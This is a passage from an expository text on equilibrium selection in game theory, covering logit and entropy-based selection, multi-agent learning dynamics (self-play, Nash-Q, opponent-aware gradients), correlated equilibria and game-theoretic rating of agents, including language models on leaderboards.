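*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) explains that logit behaviour has this property because it depends only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature, so a careful player with little at stake behaves like a careless player with a lot at stake. Giving both firms the same temperature therefore assumes that a unit of payoff means the same to each, which most of game theory does not require. Zero-sum games avoid this problem because the players approach the same equilibrium even if their temperatures differ.

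Changing the form of the errors can reverse the result too. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, replace the entropy bonus with the sum of the logarithms of a player's probabilities, which also makes uniform play the starting point. They study games in which players get a positive payoff for choosing the same action and zero otherwise. They prove that with two players, the path leads to the action with the largest sum of the square roots of the two players' payoffs. In the example, this sum is 10 + 1 = 11 for Red and 2√32 ≈ 11.3 for Blue, so the path leads to Blue.

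The square-root rule fails with three players. In one example, the players' payoffs are 16, 1 and 1 from action A, and 4.41 each from action B. The square roots add up to 6 for A and 6.3 for B, so the rule would select B, but the path leads to A.

### A start that does not matter

The most obvious objection to the limiting logit equilibrium is that its starting point, uniform random play, is a convention. Real players rarely start there. In a stag hunt, two players who have chosen stag together for years will not go through a stage of random play as their errors shrink.

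In some models the starting point doesn't affect which equilibrium is selected. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) studies a large population in which each person observes k other people's choices, treats that sample as typical, and then applies the logit rule. If some action in a two-action coordination game is the best reply whenever at least 1/k of the others choose it, the equilibrium is unique at every temperature. As the temperature falls, this equilibrium approaches the risk-dominant one.

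In the stag hunt, hare is the better choice when more than a quarter of the others choose it. With samples of three, one hare hunter in the sample is enough to make hare the better choice, so the condition holds and the population ends up hunting hare wherever it starts. If hunters sampled many more people, they would need to see several hare hunters before choosing hare, and the result would no longer apply.

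### What human play can show

Economists often use logit equilibria to describe laboratory behaviour, and Virk and colleagues cite work in which logit equilibria fit the data better than Nash equilibria do. This is good evidence that people make small-loss mistakes more often than large-loss ones. It is weak evidence about where players would end up if their errors vanished, because researchers fit the model at a positive temperature chosen to match the data.

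In the stag hunt, the same model at a temperature of 0.2 fits both a group that almost always hunts hare and a group that hunts stag 99% of the time. The limiting logit equilibrium is for everyone to hunt hare, so it matches only the first group.

There are also alternatives to the logit rule. Osawa cites a 2008 comparison by Selten and Chmura in which models of players who learn from small samples often fitted behaviour better than quantal response equilibria.

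### Entropy as a tool for solving games

Adding an entropy bonus helps compute equilibria. Simple learning rules tend to cycle in zero-sum games, and the bonus gives them a single equilibrium to approach. Cen and colleagues describe two algorithms that converge to the logit equilibrium exponentially fast, in a number of steps that barely depends on how many actions there are.

Setting the temperature low enough makes the bonus negligible, so the result is close to a Nash equilibrium. If the players have m and n actions, a temperature of ε/(4(ln m + ln n)) is enough to keep the total they could gain by deviating to at most ε. With 100 actions each and ε = 0.01, that temperature is about 0.00027. Earlier guarantees for similar algorithms required the Nash equilibrium to be unique, but this one does not.

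A fixed temperature leaves some error however long training lasts, as *NashDreamer* (2026) notes about magnetic mirror descent, a popular method that pulls strategies towards uniform play. Developers therefore often weaken the pull during training. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes how they trained Ataraxos, a system for Stratego, first with large steps and a strong pull, then with small steps and a weak one. Stratego is a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. *EMAgnet* (2026) lists such gradual weakening among the innovations behind superhuman play in the game.

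Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues use the same idea in games with many players and try to follow the path to the limiting logit equilibrium. Their method estimates payoffs from sampled play instead of reading the whole payoff table. In one test, seven players each chose among 21 programs for the board game Diplomacy, which makes about 1.8 billion combinations.

Their convergence proof covers a simpler version with exact payoffs and assumes that the path never doubles back. Theodore Turocy showed that it sometimes does. For example, in a stag hunt with three versions of stag and a hare worth 3.04, the probability of stag falls from 0.75 to 0.64 as the temperature drops to 0.917. To follow the path further, we have to raise the temperature to 0.957, where the probability is 0.40, and then lower it to zero. A program that only lowers the temperature loses the path at 0.917 and has to jump to a probability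 of about 0.23. Here the jump lands further along the same path, but in a larger game it could land near a different equilibrium.

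## Which equilibrium do learning algorithms reach?

A learning algorithm changes its strategy in small steps. In a game with several equilibria, its starting point and update rule determine which one it reaches, whether or not its designer thought about equilibrium selection.

### Starting points and update rules

Suppose two hunters in the stag hunt choose stag with probabilities p and q. The first hunter's expected payoff is 3 + p(4q − 3), which has slope 4q − 3 in p. A gradient learner raises p when this slope is positive and lowers it when the slope is negative. If p and q both start below 3/4, both hunters' slopes are negative, and the probabilities fall until both always hunt hare. If p and q both start above 3/4, the hunters end up always hunting stag.

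If one player starts above 3/4 and the other below, the outcome depends on the sum of their probabilities. The two slopes add up to 4(p + q − 3/2), so a sum above 3/2 keeps growing and a sum below it keeps shrinking. The basin of the stag equilibrium, meaning the set of starting points that lead to it, is therefore the region where the sum exceeds 3/2, which covers only 12.5% of all starting points.

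Most learning programs store a score for each action and convert the scores into probabilities with the logit formula, rather than adjusting the probabilities directly. This makes a probability change slowly when it is near 0 or 1. The payoffs and equilibria stay the same, but the stag basin grows to about 20%, so some pairs reach a different equilibrium.

Researchers often don't examine which equilibrium their algorithm reaches. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reviews studies that train agents in models of whole economies and finds that, where there are several equilibria, the studies select one "silently by initialisation". Three of them use a warm-up phase, an entropy-bonus schedule or separate training for each policy regime, and none tests whether a different initialisation would change the result.

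### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself or against agents that learn alongside it. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs.

In a two-player zero-sum game, each self-play run that converges ends with an optimal strategy. Because the equilibria are interchangeable, strategies from different runs also form an equilibrium, so the runs don't have to reach the same one. Players don't have to coordinate their learning either. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) presents rules in which each player learns separately, and shows that they converge in zero-sum games that move through a series of situations.

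In the road game, one run may produce two drivers who keep left and another run two who keep right. Both pairs score a perfect 1 in self-play. If the two conventions are equally common among runs, drivers from different runs match only half the time. In Chicken, two drivers from different runs may each have learned that the other side swerves. Both then go straight and get −12, although neither equilibrium they learned gives anyone less than −1.

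The best-known case comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give limited hints. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues, 2020) found that a leading type of agent scored about 24 out of 25 with the partner it trained with, but only about 2.5 with agents of the same type from other training runs. The agents in each run had developed their own private meanings for hints.

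Randomly relabelling the card colours for one of the players during training stopped conventions such as "a hint about red means play your newest card" from working. Cross-play scores rose to about 15, and to about 22 when the agents also learned to predict their own cards. A smaller game shows why this helps. Two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play usually settles on one of the nine, and players from different runs then average about 0.11. A player who can't tell the nine apart does best to pull the tenth, which gives 0.9 with any partner who reasons the same way.

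The method works when something in the game stands out, as focal points do for people. Nothing stands out in the plain road game, so with random relabelling, strangers match half the time.

### Nash-Q learning

In a stochastic game, the players' actions determine both their payoffs and the situation they face next. A single agent can learn to act in such a setting with Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the total future payoff from each action in each situation. After each action, the agent updates that action's estimate using the payoff it just received plus the value of the new situation. That value is the estimate for the best action available there, discounted because it lies in the future. This update is called a backup.

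With two players, the value of a situation also depends on what the other player does. Michael Littman's minimax-Q (1994) treats the estimates as the payoff table of a zero-sum game and backs up the value of that game, which is unique. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman's Nash-Q (1998) extends the idea to general-sum games by backing up the players' payoffs in a Nash equilibrium of the table. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Shoham, Powers and Grenager object that a table may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the method doesn't define which payoffs to use.

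Suppose two agents reach the following game, in which they want to go out together but prefer different events.

| | Opera | Football |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If each agent backs up the equilibrium it prefers, both record a value of 2 for reaching this game, although no outcome gives both 2. If each then plays its part in the equilibrium it assumed, both get 0. The error also spreads to earlier decisions. If the row agent can choose between entering this game and a guaranteed payoff of 1.5, it will enter the game.

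Even when all agents use the same selection rule, the backup can be unstable. Q-learning converges because each backup shrinks errors. If two tables differ by at most some amount, their backed-up values differ by no more than that amount, and discounting shrinks the difference. The value of a zero-sum game has this property, but a selected Nash payoff may not. Suppose the rule picks the risk-dominant equilibrium of the stag hunt. If the estimated value of a hare is 1.99, the rule selects stag and backs up 4. If the estimate is 2.01, it selects hare and backs up 2.01, so a difference of 0.02 in the estimate changes the backed-up value by almost 2.

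*Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gave a counterexample to a key step in the original convergence proof. The corrected theorem requires one of two conditions to hold in every table that arises during learning, and all agents must use the equilibrium it identifies:

- Some combination of actions gives every player their highest payoff.
- Some equilibrium is a saddle point, meaning that no player gains by departing from it and none is hurt when others depart.

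The stag hunt meets the first condition, so Nash-Q works there if everyone agrees in advance to back up the stag equilibrium. The opera game meets neither condition. Shoham and colleagues consider it "extremely unlikely" that a game will satisfy the conditions throughout learning. They add that even players with correct estimates don't know how to act when several equilibria are equally good. The players would need an "oracle" to coordinate them, and it is then unclear why they should learn to coordinate at all.

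In practice, having several equilibria seems to matter more for convergence than breaking the formal conditions. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested the method on two games in which agents move around a grid, and the tables violated the conditions in both. According to Rawat, learning converged in every trial of the game with a single set of equilibrium values, but in only 68–90% of trials of the game with three such sets.

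Programmers usually handle the problem by writing a selection rule into the code, but the rule may leave the choice more open than they think. In Rawat's simulation, two firms choose outputs from 0 to 9. The price is 10 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. The three pure equilibria have outputs of (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2). The program updates its values using the equilibrium with the highest joint profit, which Rawat reports to be (3, 3). But joint profit is 18 in all three, so something else must break the tie, such as the order in which the program lists them.

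In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) replace the Nash backup with a risk-averse version of the logit equilibrium. Small errors in the estimated payoffs then cause only small changes in strategy. In their tests, the method performed about as well as Nash-based methods in self-play and much better in cross-play. They acknowledge a trade-off between robustness and expected payoff. In a stag hunt, for example, risk aversion makes hare more attractive.

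### Exploring more when payoffs are low

In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, Yang and Wu (2025) try to control which equilibrium learning reaches by making players who are doing badly more likely to experiment.

Each player holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays a nearly best reply to it for a long stretch of rounds. The player then sometimes tests statistically whether the others' actions fit the belief. If they don't, the player draws a new belief at random. If they do, the player still draws a new one with probability ξ raised to a power that increases with the player's payoff, where ξ is a small number that sets how much players explore.

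Yang and Wu prove that as ξ shrinks to zero, the players spend almost all their time near equilibria in which the worst-off player gets as much as possible. In the stag hunt with our payoffs, that means both hunting stag, because each hunter gets 4 there and 3 in the other two equilibria. With ξ = 0.01, a hunter abandons a correct belief with probability 0.01⁴ when both hunt stag and 0.01³, or 100 times as often, when both hunt hare.

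This reverses the earlier result that rare mistakes lead a population to the hare equilibrium. In that model, it took more simultaneous mistakes to leave hare than to leave stag. Here a single explorer can lead everyone to leave either equilibrium, so the population stays longest in the one where players explore least. Bergin and Lipman's objection applies again, because the prediction depends on how often players explore in each equilibrium.

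The rule doesn't always select a single equilibrium. In the opera game, the worse-off player gets 1 at both pure equilibria, so the rule excludes the mixed equilibrium but leaves the other two tied. A player can exploit the tie. If the column player explores as if every payoff were 0.1 lower, the opera equilibrium becomes less stable, and the players settle on football, which the column player prefers. If both players do this, the tie returns.

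The rule also compares payoffs between players, so its choice depends on the units used for each player's payoffs. In the earlier game between two firms, Red pays the firms 100 and 1 and Blue pays each firm 32, so the rule selects Blue. If we count the first firm's profits in hundreds, Red pays each firm 1 and Blue pays them 0.32 and 32, so the rule selects Red.

The theorem's conditions are also demanding. To guarantee that play in the stag hunt is within 0.1 of an equilibrium, the paper's formulas require players to detect differences of about 0.0001 between beliefs and behaviour, and to hold beliefs on a scale with about 22 million steps. These conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary, but we can infer little from the theorem about what players would do in a realistic amount of time.

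### Anticipating how the partner will learn

An ordinary gradient learner treats its partner's strategy as fixed, while an opponent-aware learner accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the partner learns next.

In the stag hunt, the partner's slope is 4p − 3, so when the first hunter raises p, that slope rises by four times as much. With steps of size η, the partner then raises q by an extra 4η for each unit increase in p. Each unit of q is worth 4p to the first hunter, who therefore adds 4η × 4p = 16ηp to its own slope. With η = 0.05 and both hunters at the same probability p, the slope becomes 4p − 3 + 0.8p, and the value of p above which they end at stag falls from 0.75 to 0.625.

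Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, study this effect using an existing algorithm, Meta-MAPG. It adds two corrections to the ordinary gradient, one for the agent's own future learning and one for its partners'. They prove that corrections that point towards a chosen equilibrium enlarge the region around it from which learning is certain to reach it. Permanent corrections would shift the final strategies slightly away from equilibrium, so the method fades them out once the learners are close enough.

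In one version of the stag hunt, ordinary gradient learners reached the stag equilibrium from 27.0% of 441 starting points, and opponent-aware learners reached it from 42.6%. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game where both players do better by cooperating but each gains in any single round by defecting, ordinary learners cooperated in 8% of 100 runs and opponent-aware learners in 37%. Correcting only for the agent's own learning made no difference in either game. Correcting for the partner's learning produced all of the gain in the stag hunt and most of it in the prisoner's dilemma.

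The proviso about direction matters in Chicken, where the same reasoning encourages each driver to go straight to teach the other to swerve. Suppose both currently go straight. Swerving would raise a driver's payoff from −12 to −1, so the ordinary slope towards swerving is 11. But each unit of swerving lowers the other driver's incentive to swerve by 12, and the other driver's swerving would raise the first driver's payoff by 13. With η = 0.1, the correction is −12 × 0.1 × 13 = −15.6, which outweighs the 11, so both keep going straight and crash every time.

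Results with neural networks were weak. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, the median score was zero for every method. The version with only the partner correction had the highest average, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for ordinary learning, but nearly all of that average came from one run that scored 117. None of the 25 runs that switched the corrections off partway through training learned the task. The evidence therefore supports steering in games small enough to map, but provides little information about larger ones. Even in the stag hunt, most starting points led to the hare equilibrium.

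### Entropy for teams of language models

*DICE* uses an entropy bonus to coordinate teams of language models that divide up work such as planning, solving and checking. One model may act as if the team were splitting the task into parts while another acts as if they were debating a shared answer. Either convention would work if every model followed it. The paper adds the bonus to each model's objective, with a temperature that can vary by model and situation, so that the team has a single logit equilibrium as its target.

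That equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature is greater than a coupling constant, which measures how strongly changes in the agents' strategies reinforce each other. We can compute the constant for small games. In the road game, suppose the two drivers' probabilities of keeping left change by a and b. The paper's measure of reinforcement is then 4ab, and its measure of the size of the change is 4(a² + b²). The first is never more than half the second, so the constant is 1/2. In the stag hunt it is 1, and in any two-player zero-sum game it is 0 because the players' terms cancel. (The paper describes 0 as the fully cooperative case, but the road game is fully cooperative.)

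A unique equilibrium can be a bad one. In the road game, the only logit equilibrium at temperatures above 1/2 has both drivers tossing coins. In the stag hunt, the condition guarantees uniqueness only at temperatures above 1, although the equilibrium is already unique above about 0.28. At a temperature of 1, each hunter chooses stag only 6% of the time. A temperature high enough to guarantee uniqueness can therefore prevent agents from having a convention when they need one.

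The paper tests two versions of the method. One leaves the language models unchanged and learns to choose settings such as how randomly each generates text and whether it may use tools. It scored 4.3 percentage points higher on average than comparable methods across six reasoning and planning benchmarks. The other trains the models themselves and scored 8.5 points higher than other training methods.

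These are useful gains, but they don't show that the teams had a unique equilibrium. The paper says that its condition "can be conservative at LLM scale" and treats it mainly as a design principle, using measurements during training to check stability. A coordinator also sends every agent the same message about the task before they act, which could help them settle on one convention even without an entropy bonus.

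## Does a shared signal remove the problem?

The coordinator in *DICE* gives every agent the same message before they act, but two strangers on the road have no such signal. If players can base their choices on such signals, the set of equilibria is convex in every finite game, and exactly one equilibrium has the greatest entropy. In the road game, however, that equilibrium still has each driver independently choosing left or right with equal probability.

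### The traffic light

Two drivers reach an intersection at the same time, and each can go or wait.

| | Go | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Go** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **Wait** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the two pure equilibria, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/11 and has an expected payoff of 0. Both drivers wait in 83% of encounters, and they crash in one of every 121 on average.

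Suppose a light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver is equally likely to get green. A driver who sees green knows that the other sees red, and so gets 1 by going and 0 by waiting. A driver who sees red would crash by going. Both therefore obey the light, and each has an expected payoff of 1/2.

This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that comes from Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know, and privately tells each player their own part. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability of row i and column j, and let Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ be the players' payoffs. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player gains by disobeying while the other obeys:

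- Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(Aᵢⱼ − Aₖⱼ) ≥ 0 for every recommended row i and every alternative row k
- Σᵢ pᵢⱼ(Bᵢⱼ − Bᵢₖ) ≥ 0 for every recommended column j and every alternative column k.

A row player who hears "i" believes that the column player heard "j" with probability proportional to pᵢⱼ, so the first sum compares obeying with switching to k. A Nash equilibrium is the special case pᵢⱼ = xᵢyⱼ, in which the two players' recommendations are independent.

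Signals that tell the players different things can give them higher expected payoffs than a public coin toss. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives a version of Chicken in which both players get 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player swerves, and tells each player only their own move. If the other player obeys, neither gains by disobeying. A player told to swerve expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying, since the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. A player told to go straight gets 7 from obeying and 6 from disobeying, since the other will swerve. Each player's expected payoff is 5, compared with 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium and 4.5 from a coin toss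 between the two pure equilibria.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear the recommendation. Anyone who declines has to commit to a single action. For the row player, the condition is

Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(Aᵢⱼ − Aₖⱼ) ≥ 0 for every row k.

This condition is the sum of the earlier conditions over all recommendations i, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. The two concepts coincide when each player has only two actions, as Forges and Ray (2024) point out in *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots*, a review of Aumann's 1974 paper and later work on it.

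With more actions, a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. Suppose each driver in the road game can also drive with the handbrake on, which lowers that driver's payoff by 0.1 whatever else happens. A mediator tells both drivers to keep left or both to keep right, with equal chances, and always with the handbrake on. Following the mediator gives each driver 0.9. A driver who declines and always keeps left with the handbrake off matches the other only half the time and expects 0.5. The mediator's plan is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though driving on the same side with the handbrake off is always better. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes that this can happen in two-player games generally. It can't happen in a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who hears "left, handbrake on" would release the handbrake.

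### Why these sets are convex

All the conditions above are linear in the probabilities pᵢⱼ, so any weighted average of two distributions that satisfy them also satisfies them. Averaging can fail for Nash equilibria because their conditions contain the products xᵢyⱼ, and the average of two independent distributions is usually not independent. For example, two drivers who randomize separately can't produce an equal mix of "both left" and "both right". Correlated equilibrium allows this mix because it doesn't require players to randomize independently.

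Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so the set of correlated equilibria is never empty. It is also closed and bounded. The fourth step of the zero-sum proof then applies unchanged and shows that every finite game has exactly one correlated equilibrium with the greatest entropy. The same holds for coarse correlated equilibria.

In a two-player zero-sum game, this rule selects the same equilibrium as before. Let w be the row player's expected payoff in a coarse correlated equilibrium, and let x and y be the row and column players' action frequencies. No row earns more than w against y, so the value of the game is at most w, and no column gives the row player less than w against x, so the value is at least w. The strategies x and y are therefore optimal and form a Nash equilibrium. The entropy of a joint distribution is at most H(x) + H(y), and equals it only if the players'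 actions are independent. Entropy is therefore greatest when the players independently use their strategies from the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium.

### Computing the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium

Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade (2007) proposed this selection rule and two algorithms for it in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*. Maximizing entropy under linear constraints is a convex problem. Finding a correlated equilibrium, without maximizing entropy, only requires solving a linear program, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

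They also showed that the solution has a simple form. The probability of a joint action is proportional to exp(−G), where G is a weighted sum of what each player would gain by switching to each alternative. A weight is positive only if the player is exactly indifferent about that switch. With ten players and ten actions each, there are at most 900 weights, compared with ten billion joint actions. (The formula needs some correlated equilibrium to give every joint action positive probability. Otherwise, it holds only if players may gain a tiny amount by disobeying.)

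The stag hunt can be solved by hand. A hunter who switches from stag to hare gains −1 if the partner hunts stag and 3 if the partner hunts hare. With weight λ on this switch, the probabilities are proportional to exp(2λ) for both hunting stag, exp(−3λ) for each mismatch and 1 for both hunting hare. Indifference requires "both stag" to be three times as likely as a given mismatch, so exp(5λ) = 3. The probabilities are then 0.433 for both stag, 0.144 for each mismatch and 0.279 for both hare. The entropy is 1.277, compared with 1.125 for the mixed Nash equilibrium, but each hunter's expected payoff is still 3, the same as hunting hare guarantees.

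### A unique answer can be a bad one

In the road game, let a and d be the probabilities that both drivers keep left and that both keep right, and let b and c be the probabilities of the two mismatches. A distribution is a correlated equilibrium exactly when neither b nor c exceeds a or d. The uniform distribution, with probability 1/4 on each outcome, meets this condition and has the highest possible entropy, so it is the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium. It is equivalent to each driver independently tossing a fair coin, and it gives each an expected payoff of 1/2, the lowest in any correlated equilibrium of this game.

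Ortiz and colleagues justify maximum entropy by imagining players who agree on a joint strategy but want to be hard to predict. That makes sense in poker, but drivers want other drivers to predict them.

An alternative is to maximize the players' total payoff, which is also a linear program. In the road game the total is 2(a + d), which reaches its maximum of 2 whenever the drivers never mismatch. Always left, always right and any lottery between them all reach this maximum, so the rule leaves several good outcomes to choose from. In a zero-sum game the total is always zero, so the rule excludes nothing.

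Maximizing total payoff first and entropy second solves the road game. Among the distributions with the highest total payoff, the one with the greatest entropy has a = d = 1/2. A fair traffic light directs both drivers to keep left or both to keep right, and each gets 1. The entropy of this distribution is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, half that of the coin tosses. In every finite game, the distributions with the highest total payoff form a convex set, so the two-step rule always gives a unique answer. It selects "both stag" in the stag hunt, and in the opera game a fair coin between the two events, worth 1.5 to each agent.

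Convexity and a strictly concave measure ensure uniqueness, whether or not the outcome is good for the players. Selecting a good outcome requires a criterion that uses payoffs, and adding up payoffs brings back the problem of units. In the earlier game between two firms, Red has the higher total (101 against 64), but Blue has the higher total if we count the first firm's profits in hundreds. Plain entropy avoids this problem because changing a player's units does not change which distributions are equilibria.

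### Training populations of agents

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) replaces entropy with Gini impurity, 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Gini impurity is also strictly concave, so the maximum-Gini correlated equilibrium is unique. Finding it is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly, and doesn't require every joint action to have positive probability. In the road game, it again selects the coin tosses. In the stag hunt, it gives probability 15/36 to both hunting stag, 5/36 to each mismatch and 11/36 to both hunting hare, and each hunter again expects 3.

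They also consider the strictest equilibrium, in which players lose as much as possible by disobeying any recommendation. This is the fair light in the traffic-light game and the fair light between left and right in the road game. In the stag hunt, both players hunt stag with probability 3/4 and both hunt hare otherwise, for a payoff of 3.75. This rule comes closer to a good outcome but misses the best one because it requires firm incentives to obey both recommendations.

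They use these equilibria in JPSRO, a method for training a growing population of agents:

1. Measure the payoffs of the current agents against each other, which gives a meta-game.
2. Select a correlated equilibrium of the meta-game.
3. Train a new agent for each player as a best response to that distribution.
4. Repeat until no new agent gains anything.

The process converges to a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of the full game, depending on the kind of best response it uses. In tests with exact best responses, every valid coarse correlated rule reached the highest total payoff in a small trading game, where the usual rules for choosing opponents failed.

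The selection rule affects which agents the process creates, so the designer still has to choose a rule. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. Rescaling one player's payoffs multiplies every product by the same factor, so the solution doesn't depend on the units. If the two firms get nothing without a deal, it selects a lottery with a 28% chance of Red. In a negotiation game, agents trained this way did about as well with people as people did with each other.

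### Who supplies the signal?

Correlated equilibrium requires a signal that players can see and trust. Traffic lights work because a government installs them and everybody knows what red means. Marris, Muller and colleagues observe that players must also agree on the distribution the mediator draws from. A light that favours north–south traffic and one that favours east–west traffic are both equilibria. Players therefore still have a selection problem, but it is over lights instead of actions, and they need to solve it only once, before play begins.

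Aumann's 1987 paper interprets correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Suppose players start with the same beliefs about everything relevant, including each other's choices, then receive different information and always choose what is best for them given that information. An outside observer's probabilities for their choices then form a correlated equilibrium. This is a good reason to take correlated equilibrium seriously as a prediction, but it makes the selection problem larger. For example, the road game has three Nash equilibria and infinitely many correlated ones.

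In a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich (2010), which Forges and Ray describe, players followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not. Frequent disobedience can undermine the equilibrium. In Aumann's version of Chicken, a player told to go straight should obey only if the other player obeys with probability of at least 2/3.

### Copies still matter

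In the opera game, suppose the row agent lists opera twice, once for the stalls and once for the balcony. Three pairs of actions now tie for the highest total payoff, two at the opera and one at the football. The maximum-entropy distribution over these pairs gives each a probability of 1/3, so the probability of opera rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The row agent's expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.67, and the column agent's falls from 1.5 to 1.33.

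The full set of correlated equilibria does not have this defect. Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, proves that it is the only solution concept that meets a short list of requirements:

- It gives a non-empty convex set of distributions for every game and varies continuously with the payoffs.
- It never recommends an action that another single action strictly dominates.
- If it allows a distribution in two games with the same actions, it allows it in any weighted average of those games.
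- If a player's action has a clone, the mediator may divide the action's probability between the two in any fixed ratio.

The ratio must be fixed because an agent's recommendation can carry information about the other agent's. If hearing "stalls" meant the other agent was more likely to have been told opera, and hearing "balcony" meant it was more likely to have been told football, an agent who heard "balcony" might do better to disobey.

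Any rule that picks a single equilibrium breaks the last requirement, since it allows only one way to divide the probability. That is harmless by itself. The opera example is worse, because merging the copies does not give back the original answer. It is the same gap as in Nash averaging, where copies leave the set of equilibria intact but affect which one the entropy rule selects. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that copying "straight" in Chicken also changes ratings based on the maximum-entropy coarse correlated equilibrium. (Some ratings built on coarse correlated equilibria avoid the problem, as the next section explains.)

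### Steering learners towards good equilibria

Simple learning rules can reach correlated equilibria without a mediator. A player's swap regret measures how much more they would have earned by replacing every past use of one action with another. If every player's average swap regret falls to zero, the record of their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. It does not have to settle on one of them, and it did not appear to do so in preliminary experiments by Ortiz and colleagues.

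*Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) adds a selection rule to this kind of learning. It trains agents to maximize total payoff while keeping each agent's regret below a limit. During training, a neural network with information from all the agents estimates how much each agent would gain from every alternative action. When an agent's regret exceeds the limit, a penalty grows until the regret falls.

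The method reached the stag equilibrium in a repeated stag hunt, where the standard algorithms tended towards hare. In Harvest, a game in which apples stop growing back if agents pick them too greedily, its agents earned a total reward of 134, compared with 117 for MAPPO, a standard algorithm. However, rewards were distributed more equally among the MAPPO agents.

The limit on regret does not guarantee an equilibrium. The method also learned mutual cooperation in a 25-round prisoner's dilemma. Players who know which round is last gain by defecting in it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so cooperation is not a correlated equilibrium. The agents seem to have put total payoff ahead of their individual incentives. That is good if one designer controls all the agents, but an agent with a different owner could exploit them by defecting. The evidence that agents had little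 to gain by deviating in Harvest comes from the method's own regret estimates, which may miss deviations the agents never tried.

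## How can agents be rated when the game has many equilibria?

Nash averaging relies on the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium being unique, which is guaranteed only in two-player zero-sum games. On Arena, a popular language model leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user submits a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. A game built on this data needs three players, one to choose the prompt and one to choose each model.

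We could drop one of the three players, but each option has a drawback. Averaging each pair of models' results over all prompts gives a zero-sum table of models against models, in which copied prompts distort every entry. Keeping the prompts and dropping one model gives the game between agents and tasks. That game is zero-sum only if the prompt player wants models to do badly, and such a player favors prompts that defeat every model, even though those prompts don't show which model is better.

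Two methods from 2025 instead reward the prompt player for telling models apart. If the first model beats the second by a margin u, the first model player gets u, the second gets −u and the prompt player gets |u|, the same payoff as the winning model player. The three payoffs add up to |u|, so the game is not zero-sum. Even if they added up to zero, the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games would not apply, because there are three players. Such a game can have many equilibria, and a model's rating can depend on which one we use.

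### Payoff ratings

In 2019, Omidshafiei and colleagues proposed α-Rank, which rates agents in games with any number of players and any payoffs by how much time a model of evolution spends on each one. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, instead extended Nash averaging itself to such games. They rate an action by the player's expected payoff when a mediator recommends it:

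r(a) = Σ_b G(a, b) σ(b | a),

where b runs over the other players' actions, G is the player's payoff and σ is the distribution the mediator draws from. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, a recommendation reveals nothing about the opponent's action, so the payoff rating is the Nash average.

For other games they recommend a coarse correlated equilibrium that is nearly as strict as possible, meaning that players who decline the mediator's advice lose nearly as much as possible. Among the equilibria that meet this standard, they choose the one with the greatest entropy. In the road game this is essentially the fair light, and left and right both have a rating of about 1. They stop just short of the strictest equilibrium because an action that the mediator never recommends has no payoff rating, and a little slack gives every combination of actions some probability.

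One example uses results from the 2018/19 season of English football's Premier League. Two players each choose a club, one to play at home and one away, and a third player bets on the home or away side. Leicester and Crystal Palace, which ranked mid-table by average results, received the top ratings for away games.

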